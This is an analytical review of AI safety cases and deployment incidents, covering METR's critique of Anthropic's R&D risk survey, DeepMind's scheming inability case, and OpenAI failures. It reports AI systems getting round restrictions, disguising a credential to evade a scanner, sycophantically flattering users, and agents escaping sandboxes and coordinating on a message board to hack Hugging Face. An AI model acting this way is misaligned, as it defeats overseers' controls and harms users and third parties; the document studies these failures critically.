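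### Anthropic's survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* was the first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. One section concerns automated research and development. If AI could do most of the work of advancing fields such as robotics, energy, cyberwarfare or AI itself, progress might become fast enough to upset the balance of power between nations. AI systems with dangerous goals could also use the new technology to do enormous harm. Anthropic concluded that the risk of such a catastrophe was very low because Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was not close to fully automating this work.

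This is an inability argument, and Anthropic was running out of tests that the model would fail. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set of AI research tasks. It scored 0.613 on another set, where a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The test can therefore no longer rule out that equivalence, but it doesn't establish it either. Anthropic also tracked how quickly its models were improving and estimated, with low confidence, that the pace was roughly steady.

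It therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding. According to the Risk Report, none of the 16 thought this was more than 50% likely, the threshold Anthropic had set. Staff said the model couldn't manage a week of ambiguous work by itself and lacked the context about the company needed to set priorities.

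METR examined this reasoning in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The full argument has four steps, and METR objected to three of them.

| Conclusion of the step | Bridging premise | METR's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to replacing an entry-level researcher | Staff can judge this, and "under 50%" means "very unlikely" | The answers allow anything from 0% to 50%, and staff may judge badly |
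| It cannot fully automate AI research | A model that could do so could at least replace entry-level staff | None |
| It cannot fully automate research in any other dangerous field | AI research is the field that AI will automate first | Probably true, but Anthropic gave no argument for it |
| The risk of catastrophe is very low | Only full automation is dangerous | AI could speed up research dramatically while people still directed it |

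The step METR did not challenge works like a well-chosen proxy task, because replacing a junior employee is easier than automating a whole research programme.

#### The answers to the survey

The lowest answer that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was one in 1,000 had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. Let *p* be the probability that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, and *c* the probability that a catastrophe would follow if it could. The risk by this route is

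*p* × *c*

Anthropic didn't attach a number to "very low". If it means less than one in 1,000, and we know only that *p* is below 50%, the risk is sure to be that low only if *c* is no more than one in 500. If *p* were below 1%, *c* could be as high as one in ten. Anthropic could argue that *c* must be tiny because a company with a few artificial junior researchers is still a long way from catastrophe. That may well be right, but the conclusion would then depend mostly on *c*, which the survey didn't ask about. METR recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage.

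METR rated the coarse answers a significant issue and the small number of respondents a minor one. This ranking seems right, because if a thousand employees had all ticked "<50%", the range would still have been 0% to 50%.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and explained at the start that it was a main input to ruling in or out ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's policy that calls for stricter safeguards. In the table containing the crucial question, Anthropic asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. An employee could reasonably infer which answer the company expected. METR considered the wording a minor issue and didn't think it was inappropriate in itself to mention the survey's purpose.

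Five of the 16 employees did not at first choose the lowest answer. Anthropic messaged these five and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Because Anthropic followed up with only these five, it could have missed an employee who had misread the question in the other direction. METR saw only summaries of the conversations. It found no reason to suspect strong pressure, and rated this issue minor too.

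But one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic counted this person among those who thought the model fell short. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) called this miscount a significant issue. In the end, 15 people chose "<50%" and one gave no direct answer. The correction hardly changes what the survey can show about the model, but it matters for trust in the report because readers of the published version could not have discovered the error.

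METR's last objection to the survey draws on its own randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, which left it sceptical that people can accurately judge what AI does for their work. It especially doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could judge what that model might do with better tools. Anthropic acknowledged that some of the experience its staff drew on was with earlier versions of Opus 4.6.

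#### From AI research to every other field

Anthropic called AI research "the domain we understand best" and used it as an "early proxy" for other domains. Understanding a field best is a good reason to study it first, but it doesn't show that AI will automate that field first, which the argument requires.

METR thought the premise was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it. In several fields, Anthropic could have compared models with human experts, run randomised trials, or asked specialists what happened when they tried to automate their own work. Simple benchmark results might be enough for fields where models are still very weak. METR didn't investigate the premise much itself because it lacked expertise in areas such as weapons and cybersecurity. The premise could fail in a field where a computer can check each result, because a model without the judgement to run a research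 programme might still make rapid progress by trial and error.

The last step has a similar gap. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results, while people choose the overall direction. Research wouldn't be fully automated, but it might go much faster, and the danger comes from the speed. Anthropic seems to accept this elsewhere in the same section, where its recommendations for the industry describe the dangerous ability as one that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Its main argument covered only full automation.

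The survey also contained some evidence about the second half. Staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. METR's scepticism about such estimates applies here too, so they don't show that research at Anthropic had doubled in speed. But if Anthropic trusts its staff's judgement about whether the model can replace researchers, it can't easily ignore their estimates of how much the model speeds up their work.

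### Agreeing with the conclusion and not the argument

METR graded the main claims in Anthropic's report separately for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement. It agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate R&D in the key fields and that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it marked its agreement as "uncertain" on Anthropic's claim that this inability was enough to consider the risk low.

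METR's confidence that the risk was very low came largely from evidence outside Anthropic's published argument. METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately supplied examples of the model's mistakes and further data on its use inside the company. METR found this material helpful, but still needed its own tests and the record of public use to reach its conclusion.

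The review's executive summary slightly overstates the point when it says that METR would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had to rely only on the evidence in the original report. The body of the review says that METR would probably not have had enough evidence to agree fully and would have asked for much more. The body's wording is better, because rejecting the conclusion merely for lack of good evidence would be the argument from fallacy.

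Months of uneventful public use can support the claim that releasing Opus 4.6 was safe, but nobody had that evidence when Anthropic decided to release it. It is also weak evidence that a more capable successor would be safe. METR notes that neither the report nor its own review applies to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. When the review appeared in May, Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's strongest model.

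Anthropic responded by preparing two corrections. It would make clear that one employee had never directly answered the crucial question, and it would add the word "modest" to its description of the scaffolding improvements that the survey had asked about. METR therefore wrote two reviews, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and one that allowed for the expected changes. It dropped two objections from the updated review but recommended that people read the original. The corrections make the report describe the survey more accurately, but they don't provide the missing argument about other fields or about acceleration, and METR kept those objections.

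### Two reports on sabotage

METR had been more satisfied with Anthropic's arguments about the risk of sabotage, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely.

The first came in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* together with a review by Anthropic's own staff and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the models that Anthropic had deployed as of that summer and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model's misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. METR largely agreed. Anthropic (2025) says it made some edits in response to the two reviews before publication.

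In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. METR (2026) disagreed most about the alignment assessment, a set of tests for harmful tendencies. The model may have behaved better because it recognised the tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the model had been in public use for several weeks and nothing serious had gone wrong.

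The two arguments differ in structure, which may help explain why METR accepted the sabotage argument more readily. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 probably has no dangerous goals that it pursues consistently, that it lacks the ability to undermine the tests for such goals, and that its capacity for complicated hidden plans is limited. It then describes its security and monitoring, and assesses eight routes to harm one at a time. If the alignment tests missed something, the model's limited ability or the monitoring might still prevent a catastrophe. The conclusion of the R&D argument, however, depended on every premise, so a single doubtful one left it unsupported.

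The contrast is still smaller than METR's verdicts suggest. In both 2026 reviews, METR based its confidence partly on what had happened since the model's release and found that important steps in the argument needed more support.

### DeepMind's scheming inability safety case

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming because it lacked the necessary abilities. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining the argument using Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield had developed with Rushby. They published their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

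In outline, DeepMind's argument runs as follows.

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

Stealth here means acting without the overseers noticing, and situational awareness means knowing what one is and one's circumstances. The argument is valid. DeepMind supported line 1 with published work and its own threat analysis, and line 2 with tests on proxy tasks.

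#### What the tests supported

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They considered how well the tasks represented the ability being tested, how consistently the model did badly on them, and whether the failures would carry over to deployment. They then graded the support for each claim on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

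| Ability | Narrow claim | Support | Claim about deployment | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate | It lacks top human-level stealth of the kind that matters in deployment | Weak |
| Situational awareness | Current models don't reliably show the particular behaviours these tests measure | Moderate | They lack basic situational awareness of the kind that matters in deployment | Weak |

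This is the clearest example so far of reviewers grading the same evidence twice, once against the claim it directly supports and once against the claim the developer needs. The grades are judgements, and the team gave no probabilities because it thought any numbers would be highly subjective. The two graders valued having to look at the evidence from several angles but didn't find the results directly useful.

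DeepMind's argument looks stronger than its evidence because it only needs the model to lack either stealth or situational awareness. If we were 90% sure of each inability, and the two were independent, we could be 99% sure that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. But the same fault could affect both sets of tests. If the model had deliberately underperformed throughout, which researchers call sandbagging, both results would be wrong, and the second would add little to the first.

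Doubts about line 1 remain no matter how good the tests are. If confidence is 80% in line 1 and 99% in line 2, and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is about 79%.

#### What severe harm requires

DeepMind based line 1 on the argument that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI system under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. It labelled the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat model or worked example in the paper, only a short paragraph that they considered an intuitive analogy. For the premise about situational awareness, DeepMind cited two works as expert consensus. The reviewers thought these works showed at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety, which doesn't establish that a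 "basic" level is the minimum for severe harm.

The team then looked for counterexamples to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. Both disasters happened without stealth, when people with privileged access made one mistaken change and the ordinary controls failed.

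The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers suggest. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own definition, which sets the financial threshold at $1 billion. Knight lost less than half of that. CrowdStrike's outage does meet the definition, and a single case is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen.

These accidents count against DeepMind's safety case if its claim covers severe harm that doesn't involve scheming. Much of the paper speaks of severe harm "via scheming", but the top-level claim in its diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", has no such restriction. After DeepMind clarified its intentions, the reviewers understood the broad wording to be deliberate, reflecting an assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. DeepMind could still show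 that its controls are better than CrowdStrike's were, but it would have to describe them first.

#### A claim with missing terms

Many of the review's findings are about scope. "Internal deployment" could mean use by some teams at Google DeepMind, or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who maintain products that billions of people depend on. The paper also leaves unclear whether the claim covers the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards. A reader therefore can't tell how closely the tested system resembled the one in use.

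The time limit was also informal. DeepMind expected the safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers pointed out that the case relies on models lacking some abilities that developers want to improve, such as understanding their own situation, which makes an assistant more useful. They wanted DeepMind to state what behaviour would show that the case no longer held. DeepMind had listed several defeaters and judged that the case would hold despite them in the near future, but it neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

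It is unclear whether DeepMind meant the safety case to justify a deployment. The company cites it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues couldn't determine whether the case had influenced the deployment decision or was a piece of research, and chose to judge it by the standard for a deployment decision. If it was research, some of their objections are much weaker. The paper is also more explicit than many reports, which gave the reviewers far more to criticise. They praise its clear structure and public tests, and say its shortcomings reflect the state of the field.

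### Three counter-cases

The team also wrote counter-cases, as Bloomfield and two co-authors had suggested in a 2020 guide to reviewing safety cases. The team listed possible arguments against the safety case, then developed the three most promising.

The first argues that the tests cannot give adequate assurance that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the two abilities. The situational awareness tests were narrow, and the stealth tests overlapped more than you would expect from their number. DeepMind had also not proved that the model wasn't sandbagging. The counter-case depends on the combined effect of these faults, because none is decisive alone.

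It also contains a much broader objection. Tests record what a model does on particular tasks, while the safety case claims that the model lacks an ability. The reviewers argue from experience in other industries that tests alone can't justify a decision with such high stakes. This objection would apply to nearly every argument that an AI model lacks an ability, so DeepMind could not have answered it by improving its tests. The demand for proof that the model wasn't sandbagging is also very strict, and perhaps nobody could meet it. Asking for some evidence, such as results from a model known to have the ability, would be more reasonable.

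In the second counter-case, the reviewers challenge DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. DeepMind didn't specify what that oversight involved in practice. The comparison between AI systems and employees is also weak, because AI systems work faster and on a larger scale, make the same mistakes in many places at once, and can produce more than people have time to check. DeepMind had already raised some related doubts.

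The third counter-case is that DeepMind left out how the organisation builds the product, manages it and responds when something goes wrong. Capability tests examine only the product, at one moment, while regulators and engineers in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices also want to know about the organisation. The reviewers describe four independent ways a safety case based only on the product could fail. The York researchers made a similar complaint about AI safety cases, and this counter-case, too, would apply to most of the industry.

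All three are meant to show that the safety case doesn't justify deployment, but none shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro is dangerous. The team followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and nobody wrote a defence. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. The paper's main text includes no reply to the criticisms, and the reviewers describe their work as only a first response in what could be a longer exchange.

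It is also unclear how much the formal method added. Before using it, each member read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. Many of the problems in the final review were already on those lists, especially those of the more experienced members. The team thinks that, with closer contact, it could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing information. Measuring the method's value would require a second team to review the same document without it.

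The structured analysis left out some of those early doubts. One was that DeepMind treats scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when the ability might be partial. Another was that the document may not really be an inability argument. If a model is unable to cause harm only because people are monitoring it, the argument is partly about how well they monitor it, which tests of the model cannot establish.

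### Access and independence

METR learned the survey's answer options, title and wording only because Anthropic gave it nonpublic documents. It also learned about the miscounted employee from those documents. Anthropic gave METR unredacted versions of the sabotage reports as well. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case had the published papers and little else. It could tell that the paper lacked a hazard analysis, but not whether DeepMind had one internally. It spent much of its time reconstructing information that DeepMind might have been able to provide, such as a description of the system and an estimate of how much was at stake.

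METR's access came with conditions. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic examined the R&D reviews before publication and could ask METR to remove sensitive information. Anthropic could also veto publication for any reason. METR disclosed both conditions and reported that nothing was redacted. It hopes to limit companies' control to redactions in future.

A reader who knows about the veto has to wonder whether other reviews were blocked. In this case, it is reassuring that Anthropic let METR publish a review that found its evidence inadequate, and that METR was free throughout to say publicly that it was working on one. If the review had never appeared, people could have asked why. But even an unused veto might affect a review, because a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. Nothing in METR's review suggests that this happened, though it would be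 hard to detect.

An outsider can also write the risk assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot exercise that assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. METR states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. An outside assessor who writes the assessment can fit the conclusion to the evidence from the start instead of judging somebody else's attempt, but still needs the companies to cooperate.

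Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, had the power to demand an external review when Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the Trust had not used that power.

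The August report included a review by one of Anthropic's own models, Claude Mythos 5, which had access to internal messages, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes and began by declaring a conflict of interest. It generally approved of the report, but found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time. The review was far from independent, because Anthropic had trained the model and the model was assessing Anthropic's claims about models like itself. However, it probably had wider access to internal records than any outside reviewer.

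Anthropic also went some way towards answering METR's objections about R&D. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the August report extends beyond AI research to robotics, biotechnology, energy, semiconductors, weapons development and other fields. The evidence is thin. For robotics, it is one interviewee's estimate that AI had sped up research by about 10%. But Anthropic has at least begun to examine a premise it had taken for granted. It also addressed acceleration, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic believed AI was making the company's own research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

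In the same report, Anthropic raised its February rating for one of the chemical and biological risks from "very low" to "low". METR had not reviewed that part of the February report. Even if it had, it might not have found the problem from the published argument, because Anthropic's assessment left out the platforms its contractors used.

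## What happened after systems were released or put to internal use

METR agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 partly because people had used the model for months without serious trouble. Other systems have caused trouble, and OpenAI has published detailed accounts of several failures. In the four cases below, we can compare what OpenAI had tested with what happened next, although OpenAI is the main source on the tests.

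| Case | What OpenAI had tested | What it claimed or assumed | What happened | Difference that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Ability, misuse, and whether a small group of users liked it | The update was good enough to launch | It flattered users and urged impulsive actions | Property: users' approval is not the same as their benefit |
| Long conversations, 2025 | Answers to high-stakes questions, including some about suicide | ChatGPT directs people in crisis towards help | Safeguards sometimes weakened after many messages | Inputs: a long conversation is not a short exchange |
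| Long-running model, 2026 | Behaviour on tests meant for shorter tasks | The model was fit for limited, monitored internal use | It got round restrictions in order to finish tasks | Time: hours or days of work give a model more chances to misbehave |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | The isolated environment in which agents ran | The environment would contain them | Agents got out and broke into other systems | Configuration: the agents lacked the released product's safeguards |

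### An update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering or agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The release finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

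Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on real users, the small group that tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But no launch test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI released the update because of the good response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

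Users' approval is a poor test for sycophancy because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. A sycophantic update would be at least as likely as a good one to do well in the A/B test, so the result was no evidence against sycophancy and may even have been weak evidence for it. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model. The A/B test counted ratings of this kind, among other things, so to some extent it checked whether the training had worked rather than whether it had been good for users.

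OpenAI thinks several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately may together have caused the sycophancy. This resembles the fallacious composition that Greenwell and colleagues found in the airspace study. But OpenAI had also tested the combined update, so better tests of it would have helped only if one of them had measured sycophancy.

The mismatch occurred in an internal decision, and readers had no safety argument to check. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance and said little about it in the release notes. It has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative. That seems sensible, though hindsight may make the testers' unease look more significant than it was. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel the same way about updates that turn out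 well.

### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI described ChatGPT's protections in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), after some people had used ChatGPT during acute crises with results the company called heartbreaking. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to withhold self-harm instructions and direct people to a crisis line, and classifiers block some of the answers that get past this training. But OpenAI acknowledged that these safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later.

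The controlled studies of multi-turn conversations found a similar decline with simulated users. OpenAI's statement is evidence that it also happens with real users, but it doesn't include a rate or the conversation length at which the risk rises. It also doesn't describe the tests OpenAI had relied on, so this case is less well documented than the others. Even an accurate test of first answers would support a claim only about the start of a conversation.

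According to the same statement, GPT-5 gave inadequate answers in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. This compares the two models, but to judge harm we would need to know how often each gave inadequate answers. A 25% reduction could be from 20% to 15%, or from 0.2% to 0.15%.

OpenAI later published rates of acceptable responses. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers about suicide 91% of the time, up from 77%, and that OpenAI considered it over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. These rates are much closer to evidence of deployment safety, but how reassuring they are depends on how the 95% was calculated. If it is the share of whole conversations without a failure, up to one difficult conversation in 20 goes wrong. If it is the share of single replies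 without a failure, and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 risky replies has only about a 36% chance of containing no failure.

In May 2026, nine months after acknowledging the problem, OpenAI announced further changes, this time to help ChatGPT notice risk that builds up gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

### Internal use of a long-running model

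OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discusses a model that can work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a mathematical conjecture of Paul Erdős. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring, then saw failures that its existing tests had not captured.

In one case, the model was told to improve the training of a small language model and post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on included instructions to post results to the GitHub website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions meant to prevent this. Earlier models had given up when they met the restrictions. A test of those models could have accurately shown that they stop at a barrier, but the finding would no longer have held once a more persistent model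 was in use.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model disguised the credential until the scanner no longer recognised it. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome. A safeguard that checks actions individually supports a claim about each action, but the developer needs a further premise to make a claim about the whole task.

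OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows whole sessions and can interrupt them. It then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. The test favoured the safeguards because OpenAI had designed them in response to failures like these. One of the misses rated low severity was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop. It timed out before running, so the low rating may be partly due to luck.

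OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. One day earlier, an internal alarm had led its staff to agents that were breaking into other computers. The report may have been accurate, because it covered only one model under the new monitoring, but it would have been wrong to read it as covering all of OpenAI's agents.

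### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing those agents' hacking ability internally. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents found ways out and shared what they learned on a message board they had improvised. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, mainly to look for solutions to the test. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) cites METR's figures of about 1,200 agents using the message board and roughly 700 attacking Hugging Face.

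OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox. The agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody had known about, so the sandbox had passed its tests even though it could not contain these models.

The agents also lacked safeguards that customers' versions have, including the product's standing instructions, its classifiers and an automatic review of risky actions. After the breach, OpenAI measured how readily a model would attack infrastructure during the same hacking test, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The breach therefore doesn't show that the product is dangerous, and reassuring test results for the product couldn't have shown that the experiment was safe.

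Safeguards that make agents a hundred times less likely to attempt an attack may still not be enough. Suppose 10% of agents would attempt an attack without safeguards and 0.1% would with them. If OpenAI runs 1,000 protected agents that act independently, the chance that at least one attempts an attack is still about 63%. In the actual breach, the agents did not act independently, because the message board made one agent's discovery available to all the others.

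It was reasonable for OpenAI to run tests without all its usual safeguards, because a developer needs to know what the model can do when those safeguards fail. Bowen and colleagues recommended testing both with and without them. But such a test is itself a use of the system, with its own setting and ways of causing harm. The developer needs a separate argument that the test is safe to run, and can't make that argument from evidence about the released product.

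OpenAI also says it had software for monitoring agents' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what the attack looked like, and had improved its monitoring techniques in the meantime.

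An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents using a message board but decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI says one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet as early as late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in July did not realise how significant this was. Each observation was a defeater for the claim that the sandbox contained the agents. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

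Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the agents' takeover of one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July.

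### California's allegations

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the breach and other incidents. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI puts safeguards into its released models but deliberately omits or removes them when it trains and experiments, and that it misled the public about how it conducts those experiments. No court has yet decided these allegations, but they can be compared with what OpenAI conceded in August.

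| Assurance that California calls misleading | What OpenAI has conceded | What could still be in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| It applied appropriate safeguards throughout development | It did not extend its product's safeguards to all internal tests | Which safeguards are appropriate for a test of dangerous abilities |
| It monitored its models robustly | It did not run its reasoning monitors on the tests in question | Whether the assurance covered every test |
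| It tested models in sandboxes strong enough to hold them | Agents got out through previously unknown flaws | What OpenAI knew about the weakness, and when |

OpenAI's account therefore supports much of the complaint's factual basis. Whether the assurances were misleading depends on their exact wording and on how a reasonable reader would have understood them. OpenAI says that before the breach it was monitoring many of its most advanced training runs and a large majority of its staff's use of coding agents. A statement that it monitored its models would have been true of those runs and uses, but most readers wouldn't think to limit it to them.

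California alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from Headwaters Wire, reports one specific charge, that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring called for in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. If that is right, the published policy described a safeguard that did not fully exist, and anyone who used the policy as evidence of safe testing was relying on a false premise.

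The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI says that its own security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, that its staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and that it then notified Hugging Face. This difference matters for any claim about monitoring, because OpenAI's monitoring eventually worked only if the August account is right.

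In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objects that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, also quotes him as saying that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has cooperated constructively with the Attorney General's office. California instead accuses the company of obstructing its investigation.

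Pusateri is right that OpenAI isn't alone. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. This is a fair reply to the charge that OpenAI is unusually reckless, but not to the charge that it misled people, because its assurances could be misleading even if every competitor had the same trouble. Pusateri's reply was a statement to the press, and OpenAI may have a better answer in court.

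### Forecasts compared with what happened

Incidents show that something went wrong but rarely how often it does. Williams and colleagues come closest to measuring that frequency. Their replayed conversations predicted misbehaviour in ChatGPT fairly well, and for GPT-5.4 they registered three hypotheses in advance.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Replaying predicts rates better than assuming that nothing will change | Not supported (*p* = 0.66) |
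| Replaying predicts rates better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts | Supported, but only just (*p* = 0.047) |
| No new kind of misbehaviour occurs in 0.003% or more of ChatGPT traffic | Consistent with the data, since their audit found none |

The *p*-value is the probability of seeing an advantage at least this large if replaying were no better, and researchers conventionally require it to be below 0.05. The first result is weaker evidence against replaying than it looks, because many rates stayed similar from one model to the next. But a developer can't cite the study as proof that replaying generally beats the simplest forecast. The researchers had also updated their software after GPT-5.4 came out, so the forecasts weren't quite what OpenAI could have produced before the release.

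The threshold in the third hypothesis is low, but ChatGPT is a very large product. If a service sends 100 million replies a day, a new kind of misbehaviour that appears in just under 0.003% of them could still occur almost 3,000 times a day.

The researchers tracked how much each kind of misbehaviour varied while a single model was in use. For the typical category, this variation was greater than the change from one model to the next. Some of it probably came from updates to the model's instructions, and some from changes in what people asked. This drift is the most awkward finding for a claim that is supposed to hold for a year, because a forecast that is accurate for the first few weeks may be wrong later in the year. The developer therefore has to keep measuring.

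To find out how much of the error came from the replay software, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations. Changes in what users wrote could not explain any difference from its real behaviour in this test. They concluded that with a perfect copy of the product's environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

This method might have caught the earlier GPT-4o problem, since excessive flattery would appear in ordinary conversations and the method includes a search for new kinds of misbehaviour. The evidence that this search works is one retrospective success, in which the researchers applied it to GPT-5.1 and found the misuse of the web browser as a calculator, which was new at the time. Failures in long conversations would be harder to catch, because the new model writes only the last reply and an older model has written the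 rest. A breach like the one at Hugging Face is even further from what the study tested. The study's main results exclude coding agents, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that forecasts will hold after a sudden change in what models can do.

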